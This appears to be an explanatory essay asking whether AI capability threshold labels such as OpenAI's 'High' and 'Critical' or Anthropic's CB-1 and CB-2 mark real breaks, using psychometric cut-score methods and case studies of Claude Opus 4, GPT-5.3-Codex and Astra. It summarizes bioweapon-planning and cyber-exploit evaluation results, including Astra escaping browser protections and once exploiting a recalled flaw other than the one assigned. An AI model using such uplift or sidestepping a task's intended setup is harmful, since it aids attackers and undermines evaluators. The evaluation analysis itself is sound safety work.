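# Capability threshold labels for AI models: real breaks or products of test cutoffs?

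## What is a capability threshold label, and what would make it a real break?

AI developers test new models for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish a verdict on each, usually as a label. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical", Anthropic uses "CB-1" and "CB-2", and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". Each label refers to a capability threshold, a level of capability that the developer described in advance in a safety framework and at which it requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers with such frameworks. A threshold label means that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that the developer will treat it as if it had.

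Capability threshold labels change in steps, even if the underlying capability grows continuously. A model rated "Critical" may differ in kind from a predecessor rated "High", or it may have scored just past a cutoff that someone set on a continuous scale. Readers can't tell which from the label alone. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and mental traits, have long faced the same question about psychiatric diagnoses and exam grades, and many of their methods apply to AI labels too.

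### One label taken apart

On September 1, 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. By November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* had covered the release of a model for security researchers, which OpenAI rated "Critical" after rating the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber "High".

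A rating like this starts from a written description. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for each level in each of three areas, and they describe events in the world, such as attacks on real, well-defended systems. Nobody can responsibly stage those events to test a model, so the developer runs substitute tests and someone must decide what result is enough. The standard can be a number fixed beforehand, but often it is a judgment over many kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concedes that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive.

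The decision determines when OpenAI requires safeguards. At "High", it requires them before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the 2025 text, the company must also halt further development at "Critical" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

The table summarizes the thresholds in version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's (July 2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (April 2026). OpenAI's text is the oldest and may be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new version. "Uplift", a term Google DeepMind relies on, means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

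| Developer and level | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline |
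| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Is a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
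| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2: substitutes for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to novel weapons | No threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly through automated research |
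| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Acceleration: has sped AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

The short names CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The policy itself refers to non-novel and novel weapons. Its footnotes clarify that the experts in question number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and that the weapons could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The empty cell is there because Anthropic tests its models' cyber skills and publishes the results, but its policy has no threshold for them. A model rated "Critical" by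 OpenAI for its cyber skills could therefore have no comparable label under Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic also numbers its safeguards, using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that outsiders easily mistake for levels of capability. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, the term covered both models and protections, but since October 2024 it has meant only a group of safeguards. ASL-3 includes classifiers that screen dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, a search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An "ASL-3 model" is therefore a model that runs behind ASL-3 protections, and the label doesn't specify what the model can do. The same level can also be the minimum for very different capability thresholds. Anthropic plans to keep protections at ASL-3 or better for CB-1,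 and for CB-2 it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses.

In its notes on a March 2025 revision, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It was explaining why it would no longer define the next full tier of tests before building a model of the current tier. Its reason was that a model may reach a threshold in biology long before it reaches one in AI research. The remark doesn't show that the thresholds are arbitrary, because it isn't about whether there is a jump within a single area such as biology.

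### Ability, items and cuts

Nobody observes a model's skill at cyberattack directly, any more than a teacher observes a pupil's skill at arithmetic. What they observe is answers. Psychometricians call the unseen ability a latent trait and infer it from performance on test items, with a formula for how the two connect. A common one is the logistic item curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

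P is the probability that a test-taker solves the item. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so only the difference between them matters, and *a* sets how sharply the item separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above. With *a* = 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, which rises to 73% with one more unit of ability and 88% with two. With *a* = 5, the chance rises from about 8% half a unit below the difficulty to about 92% half a unit above it. This steepness is a property of the item, so success can seem to jump suddenly even when ability rises evenly.

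A cut score is the lowest test score that earns the label. If a test has 40 items, all of difficulty 0 and with *a* = 1, and the cut score is 30, the expected score reaches the cut where P is 0.75, at an ability of ln 3, or about 1.10. A model at 1.05 has an expected score of 29.6, and a model at 1.15 has an expected score of 30.4. Leaving luck aside, only the second gets the label, though the curve has no jump at 1.10 and the expected scores differ by less than one item. If the developer swaps in items that are one unit easier and keeps the cut at 30, the ability needed to reach it drops to about 0.10.

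The formula assumes that a single trait explains the answers, which is probably too simple for these thresholds. Several of OpenAI's descriptions join two different accomplishments with "or". A team that wants a novel weapon also needs design, testing, formulation and dissemination, and a model might be good at some of these and bad at others. One dimension is still the right place to start, because if a label can mislead in that case, adding dimensions is unlikely to fix it.

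Scores also need something to compare them with. Norm-referenced scoring compares test-takers with each other, as when a university grades on a curve and the top tenth get an A however well or badly the whole year did. Criterion-referenced scoring compares each candidate with a fixed description of what they must do, as in a driving test, which everyone may pass. Capability thresholds are criterion-referenced in form. Some use earlier technology as a baseline: OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic asks what a weapons team would need in a world that had only the best models of 2023. Because those dates are fixed, the bar doesn't move as models improve, and a whole generation of models can clear it. Google DeepMind brings in a comparison with other current models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It may then take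 into account what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Two models that meet the same description could therefore get different safeguards because other public models, or the protections on them, had changed.

### Three things a break could be

People can mean different things when they call a threshold real, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

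A real break may mean a *break in structure*, where models or people fall into two distinct groups on the latent trait, with few cases between. For example, most adults either can ride a bicycle or cannot, and learners are in between for only a few afternoons, so if a whole town took a riding test, the scores would cluster at both ends. To show the same for AI models, a researcher would need to give many models several tests that differ in content, and find that few models fall in the middle of the trait itself and that the same models land on the same side each time. A gap on one test is weak evidence, because items with high discrimination (*a*) will produce a gap even when ability is evenly spread. A gap can also come from the choice of models, if nobody tested the middling ones.

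Or they may mean a *break in trend*, where capability starts rising faster than its earlier trend predicts. A child, for example, grows about five centimetres a year and then, in adolescence, eight or more. Showing such a break requires a series of dated measurements, a forecast fitted only to the early ones, and later results that stay above the forecast by more than its margin of error. The choice of scale matters, since growth by a constant factor is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary one. Anthropic's example uses the logarithmic scale. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress makes it 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

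A *break in consequence* occurs when harm rises steeply at some level of capability, even though capability itself rises smoothly. A burglar whose ladder grows by a rung a week gains nothing for months, until the ladder reaches the window. Showing such a break would require measuring harm, or a fair proxy for it, at several levels of capability, for example through trials of how far people get with weaker and stronger models, or through records of real attacks. Two measurements, one on each side of the line, are not enough, because a steady rise in harm would also make the second larger than the first.

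None of the three implies either of the others. The adolescent grows through every height, and the ladder may have grown at the same pace all year.

None of the frameworks claims a break in structure in this sense, but some of their AI research thresholds are defined as breaks in trend. Anthropic's second route to its threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and one of OpenAI's routes to "Critical" is a fivefold increase. These thresholds also need not describe any single model. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic judged in a report dated November 9, 2026 that its newest model had not met the threshold, then stated in a stock-market filing the next day that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. These thresholds still depend on a cutoff. Zinner writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in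 an unredacted Anthropic report from August, just below the threshold of 2.

For weapons and cyberattacks, AI developers describe thresholds in terms of consequences. OpenAI writes of removing bottlenecks, Anthropic writes of the primary barrier, and Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. In a summary of its levels, OpenAI also describes "High" as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" as opening unprecedented new ones. This language suggests that the danger changes sharply once a model reaches a certain capability, but the formal definitions often require less. OpenAI sets its thresholds where capability brings a "meaningful increase" in the risk of severe harm, by which it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of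 damage. Risk that rises at a constant rate will eventually have increased by a meaningful amount. A threshold marks a real break in consequences only if most of the increase happens near it, which is an empirical claim that the definition does not establish.

A label can be useful even if it marks no break. A car's fuel light comes on at a level where nothing changes in the engine; the manufacturer picks that level because it leaves enough fuel to reach a filling station. Google DeepMind sets its "alert thresholds" in the same way, to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its "High" level in AI research, by which point it wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that "Critical" will require. Proof that capability rises smoothly past such a line would not be an objection to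 it, but a developer can still place the line badly, either too late to prepare or so early that staff learn to ignore it.

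## How do AI developers decide that a model has reached a level?

Developers start with automated question sets and computer tasks, which are cheap enough to run on every version of a model. They then move on to more expensive tests. Experts may spend days probing the model, and volunteers may attempt a task with and without its help. Staff write up the results, colleagues criticize the report, and a few senior people decide.

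According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company tested versions of the model from several points in training, including some without safety training, and compiled the scores that any version had reached. Its Frontier Red Team summarized the findings, and its Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed them independently. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed.

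Many of these tests can only help to *rule out* a threshold, that is, to show that a model is below it. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to do so. To *rule in* a threshold, that is, to show that a model has reached it, a developer needs a test that only a dangerous model would pass, which is much harder to build.

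Failing a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is above a threshold. A model above the threshold would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model below it 50% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 17%. Now suppose that models improve until 90% of those below the threshold pass. A pass then raises the chance only to about 10.5%, and evaluators call such a test saturated.

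### Biology at Anthropic

For Opus 4, the relevant threshold was CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its wording is close to that of today's CB-1, which refers to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic had set a cutoff for most of its tests.

| Test | Line | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Average score of experts, 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
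| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts or better on at least 27 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 72% |
| Planning trial with volunteers | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control score, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
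| Three days of probing by biosecurity experts | None, the experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in some steps, but critical errors remained |

None of these lines determined a model's level. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions, and Anthropic had released it without ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one long task, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, scored between the two lines on both long tasks. Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation in that range, and the model stayed at ASL-2.

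The planning trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes, because it compared people with and without the model. Groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without a model averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made critical errors.

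Opus 4's result was 2.53 times the control score, below the 2.8 cutoff, so the risk was acceptable by that measure alone. Anthropic judged the result too close to the cutoff to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. Both averages had a margin of error of 13 points, and if they were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

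No result could have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times that. Anthropic also expressed this line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference between scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain was 0.75. The trial could therefore help show that a model was below the threshold, but it could provide almost no evidence that a model had reached it. Anthropic itself considered such written exercises much weaker stand-ins for the real task, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

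Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it could not clearly rule that out, so its policy required a higher standard of safeguards. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic explained that this standard applied if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. A rule like this makes sense if missing a real danger does far more harm than adding a needless safeguard.

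Planning also affected the timing. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and to start improving the protections while they were in use. It also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

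For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the harder question was whether the model had reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which meant being able to raise a second-tier state's bioweapons program to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic judged that it had not, but admitted that ruling this out was "less clear" than it would like. In a trial with experts, participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors with this model than with earlier ones, though the remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. Much of the doubt came from the threshold itself, and more thorough testing of the model would not have removed it. Information about state weapons programs is restricted, so Anthropic had only a limited idea of what such a program lacks and how a model's skills would change the risk.

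The same system card describes a case in which a test score led to a judgment by staff. To help rule out its AI research threshold, which then meant fully automating an entry-level researcher, Anthropic used a set of research tasks with a cutoff of 0.6. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. A score above the cutoff called for closer scrutiny, which included a survey of 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users of the company's coding tool. The threshold would count as ruled out if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 thought it could, and the median estimate was twofold. The result was clear, but the rule was lax, since the threshold could still have been ruled out if eight of the 18 had said yes. Anthropic then made the verdict matter less by promising a report on sabotage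 risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which it wrote would spare it "difficult calls about edge cases".

After that, the trials changed along with the models, so scores from different trials can't be compared directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial". *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which people made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. That suggests progress between those two models, but the result isn't on the same scale as the 2.53 from 2025. The upper threshold also changed, from CBRN-4, which was about state programs, to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts in work on novel weapons.

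By July 2026 Anthropic was relying partly on comparisons between models. It began its assessment of Claude Opus 5 by judging that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This saves work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one, and an overall comparison can miss a gain in one area. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to get Opus 5 reliably right.

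Anthropic had reached a similar view of its thresholds. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

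Anthropic could still add safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it had also hoped to use crossed thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, and it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action.

### Cyberattacks at OpenAI

Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't, and another program can often check. Anthropic still set no cyber threshold. It said the main reason was high uncertainty about whether a single attack could do catastrophic damage.

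In December 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, did not reach "High" in cybersecurity, but expected models to do so soon. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, received the label in February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) derives three necessary skills from past attacks that did severe harm: finding and exploiting advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI assigned one test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. A model had to reach all three thresholds to be rated "High", but reaching them was not enough, because the tests left out much of what makes real targets hard to attack, such as active defenders. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership had reviewed those results along with other evidence.

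GPT-5.3-Codex reached all three, but its advantage over GPT-5.2-Codex varied a lot between tests. The two models tied on the test of finding and exploiting flaws. The new model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios that tested start-to-finish attacks in a simulated network, up from eight. It scored 90% on the consistency test, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had withheld the label from GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked consistency. The consistency test consisted of three attempts at each of 34 tasks, so a difference of three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102.

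Outside tests by Irregular, a security company, showed no clear jump in cybersecurity ability from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which had no "High" label in cybersecurity, matched or beat the newer model in all three categories of challenges. The comparison is loose because Irregular tested the two models with different harnesses (the software that handles a model's tools, memory and context during a test). In a harder Irregular test of multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges.

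The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain GPT-5.3-Codex had the capabilities that define "High". It applied the label because it could not rule them out. Chief executive Sam Altman put it more firmly in public, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The same article reported the company's admission that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

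Astra's "Critical" label also began as a precaution. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical". It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and Axios covered the likely release delay in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

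Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced that it had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra met the threshold. It did not date the individual tests, so outsiders can't fully separate what it knew in early August from what it learned afterwards. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead got in using a different published flaw that it recalled. So OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The results from this set are probably part of the new evidence. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used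 two flaws that nobody had reported before.

The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

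Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of the two routes to "Critical" requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI published no pass mark for "many", so whether these successes are enough is a judgment. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported the verdict from a company briefing, which confirms the announcement but did not test the model independently.

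Even so, this is much better evidence that a model has reached a level than anything in the biology trials. A working attack on the current version of a browser demonstrates the dangerous ability directly, which a written plan for a weapon does not. Testers can also get this evidence in hours, while a laboratory study can take so long that the model is replaced before the study ends.

### What a precautionary label reports

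Only one of these verdicts is a positive finding, which means that the developer believes the model fits the threshold's description. A precautionary label means that the developer has not been able to rule that out.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | Precautionary, with ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CBRN-4 | Judged not crossed, but without a clear rule-out | Anthropic |
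| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Judged not reached | OpenAI |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Precautionary | OpenAI |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Precautionary | OpenAI |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Positive finding | OpenAI |
| September 3, 2026 | Astra | High, biology and chemistry | Precautionary | OpenAI |

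The last row shows how easily a summary can obscure this difference. In the summary of its preparedness findings, OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" the "High" level in biology and chemistry. In the detailed assessment, it wrote that it was treating the model as "High" as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change this. Astra had passed three of four tests, two of which OpenAI thought might be saturated. One of the three it passed was a multiple-choice test with a pass mark of 80%. Astra answered only 63% of the questions correctly, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training can't hide an ability, and this raised the score to 90%.

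Counting refusals this way is prudent if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but it makes the 90% an upper bound on Astra's knowledge, as OpenAI acknowledges. The score passed the threshold because of how OpenAI chose to count refusals.

A precautionary label therefore depends on the available evidence as much as on the model. If two companies had identical models, one might not apply the label because a long laboratory study had found that novices gain little from the model, while the other might apply it because it had only quiz questions on which the model scores near the maximum. The label on a single model can also change as evidence accumulates. Anthropic could have removed the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4 after further tests, without changing the model.

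A model may receive a precautionary label because its abilities jumped, or because slow progress carried it past the last easy test that could have ruled the threshold out. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the dates in the table don't show which one occurred. Astra's change from a precautionary label to a positive finding isn't clear evidence of a jump in ability either, because OpenAI had been running more tests in between.

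## Where do cut scores come from, and how often do they misclassify?

Developers set cut scores beforehand for many of the tests in the last section, such as 80% on a multiple-choice test or 2.8 times the score of a control group. Exam boards and licensing bodies have set cut scores for decades and have developed methods for doing so.

Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, distinguish a performance standard from a passing score. A performance standard describes in words the lowest level of competence adequate for some purpose. A passing score is the point on a test's scale that represents that level. In an AI safety framework, the capability threshold is the performance standard and the cut score is the passing score. A panel setting a cut score creates two groups by turning a policy decision into a location on a scale. According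 to Cizek and colleagues, measurement theorists widely accept that the panel isn't searching for an existing boundary between the groups.

### Panels and borderline candidates

In the Angoff method, a panel of judges first agrees on what an imaginary borderline candidate is like. *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (Assessment Strategies Inc., 2014) equates this candidate with a minimally competent one. Each judge then estimates, for every test item, the chance that the candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums is the cut score.

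Here is a hypothetical panel of three judges for a five-question electricians' exam:

| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.40 |

The average is 2.83, so a candidate needs three correct answers. If judge A had decided alone, the candidate would have needed four. Ricker uses the standard deviation of the judges' sums, here 0.38 of a question, as the standard error of the cut. That probably overstates the error, because an average of three judges varies less than a single judge does (0.22 of a question, if the judges are independent). Neither figure accounts for the possibility that all three judges have the same mistaken idea of a borderline electrician.

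In the bookmark method, the organizers arrange the items from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a bookmark at the last item that a borderline candidate would probably get right. Someone has to define "probably", and a two-in-three chance is a common choice. The effect of that choice can be calculated with the logistic item curve from the first section, for a 40-item test with eight items at each of five difficulties (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2), all with *a* = 1, and a bookmark at an item of difficulty 0. If "probably" means a 50% chance, the borderline ability is 0 and the cut score is 20. If it means two in three, the borderline ability is 0.69 and the cut score is about 25. At 80%, the cut score is about 29. A perfectly consistent judge would move the bookmark to compensate. If the judge leaves it in place, changing the definition from 50% to 80% raises the cut score by about nine items,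 even though the judge hasn't decided to set a higher standard.

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, list eight methods and say that none is perfect or purely objective. They advise using a panel of 10 to 15 judges. Policymakers may then move the panel's cut score, for instance because they would rather pass a marginal student than fail one. Different panels using the same method can also set different cut scores, and Cizek and colleagues name the choice of judges as a source of variation. The professional testing standards they quote call for a panel large and representative enough that a second one would reach much the same result.

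The contrasting-groups method, one of those Zieky and Perie list, uses real people instead of imaginary candidates. Judges sort them into competent and not competent, then look for the score that best separates the two groups. AI developers can't easily do this for a weapons threshold, because they would need several models they already knew to be above it.

Cizek and colleagues also write that a one-word label such as "Proficient" may have little technical basis and still carry rhetorical force. The same is true of "High" and "Critical". If the total score decides the category, adding a detailed description creates another problem, because there will almost always be some test-takers who have skills the description leaves out or lack skills it includes. Astra fits this pattern, since it broke out of a current browser's protections but solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges.

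### Who was in the comparison group?

Other cut scores are based on the distribution of scores in a comparison group, or norm group. An IQ test has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so a cutoff of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the norm group score below 70, regardless of what those people can do. A cutoff 1.5 standard deviations below the mean would label about 6.7%. These shares drift among people tested later, as the norms age. Either cutoff can be calculated whether or not there is a gap in ability at that score.

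AI developers often use human experts as the norm group. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions with images, and used the experts' average score of 22.1% as the cut score. A model could therefore beat the experts and still get most questions wrong. Beating them may matter anyway, since a novice with no expert to ask would gain from a model that does better than one. But the cut score depends on which experts took the test. A specialist in plant viruses and a specialist in influenza would probably score differently on the same questions.

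The size of the expert group matters most when a developer reports a percentile, the share of experts the model outscored. If a model beats nine of ten experts, its estimated percentile is the 90th, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about the 56th to above the 99th. If it beats 90 of 100, the interval runs from about the 82nd to the 95th.

Tired or bored experts will mostly score below their ability, which lowers the expert baseline and makes it easier for a model to pass. The same experts will set a higher baseline if the developer pays them for correct answers and gives them the time and tools they would have at work. Neither baseline is wrong, but readers need to know which one the model beat.

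The norm group can also consist of other models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry association of AI developers, describes "relative" assessments. In one example, a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model that it had judged safe enough to release. This can support a rule-out without anyone deciding what score would be dangerous, but not a rule-in, because a model may beat all its predecessors and still be harmless. For harder cases, the report describes "bottleneck" assessments, which test for the skills that experts believe stand between an attacker and severe harm. These are closer to criterion-referenced tests, but their quality depends on how well the experts have identified the bottleneck.

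Some pass marks are round numbers, such as OpenAI's 80%, or the 50% and 80% that Anthropic used for its long virology tasks. A round number may come from careful work with a panel, but a reader can't tell from the number whether it did.

Many companies are vaguer still about how much risk they accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. The researchers also found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. They acknowledge that their scoring involved judgment, and they graded what companies had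 written, which may differ from what companies do. A threshold with an exact number can still be badly set, as in Anthropic's planning trial, where no model could have reached the upper line.

### How often luck decides

Even a correctly placed cut score will misclassify some test-takers by chance. A test-taker's *true score* is the average they would get over many repeated, independent tests. People can't be tested this way because they would learn from repeating the exam, but evaluators can run a model many times with no memory of earlier runs. Averaging the results evens out chance variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which questions were chosen for the test.

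The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. For a test with a known reliability (the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions), the formula is:

SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

An IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.98 has a standard error of measurement (SEM) of about 2.1 points. If a test has *n* independent items and the test-taker has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, the SEM of the percentage score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 45%, the SEM is 7.9 percentage points with 40 items and 2.5 with 400.

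The next table applies this to a cut score of 50%. It shows a model's chance of passing at several true success rates and two test lengths.

| True success rate | Passes a 40-item test | Passes a 400-item test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 45% | 32% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 55% | 79% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

A model with a true rate of 45% should fail, but it passes the short test about one time in three. The longer test nearly eliminates that error. A model exactly at the line has about an even chance on either test, and more items won't change that. (The figures are slightly above 50% because a score of exactly half counts as a pass.)

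*Classification accuracy* is the share of test-takers whom a cut score puts on the same side as their true score. Nobody observes true scores, so the standards quoted by Cizek and colleagues call for an estimate of how many people would get the same classification if they took the test twice. For the model at 45%, two runs would give the same classification only 57% of the time on the 40-item test, compared with 95% on the 400-item test. AI developers could publish this agreement rate fairly cheaply for automated tests.

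Accuracy also depends on how ability is distributed across models. If half of all models had a true success rate of 25% and the other half 75%, even the 40-item test would classify over 99.9% of them correctly, and moving the cut score a few items either way would make little difference. A real gap in ability would therefore make errors rare. If ability is continuous, errors are concentrated among models near the cut score, which are also the models whose labels people will dispute.

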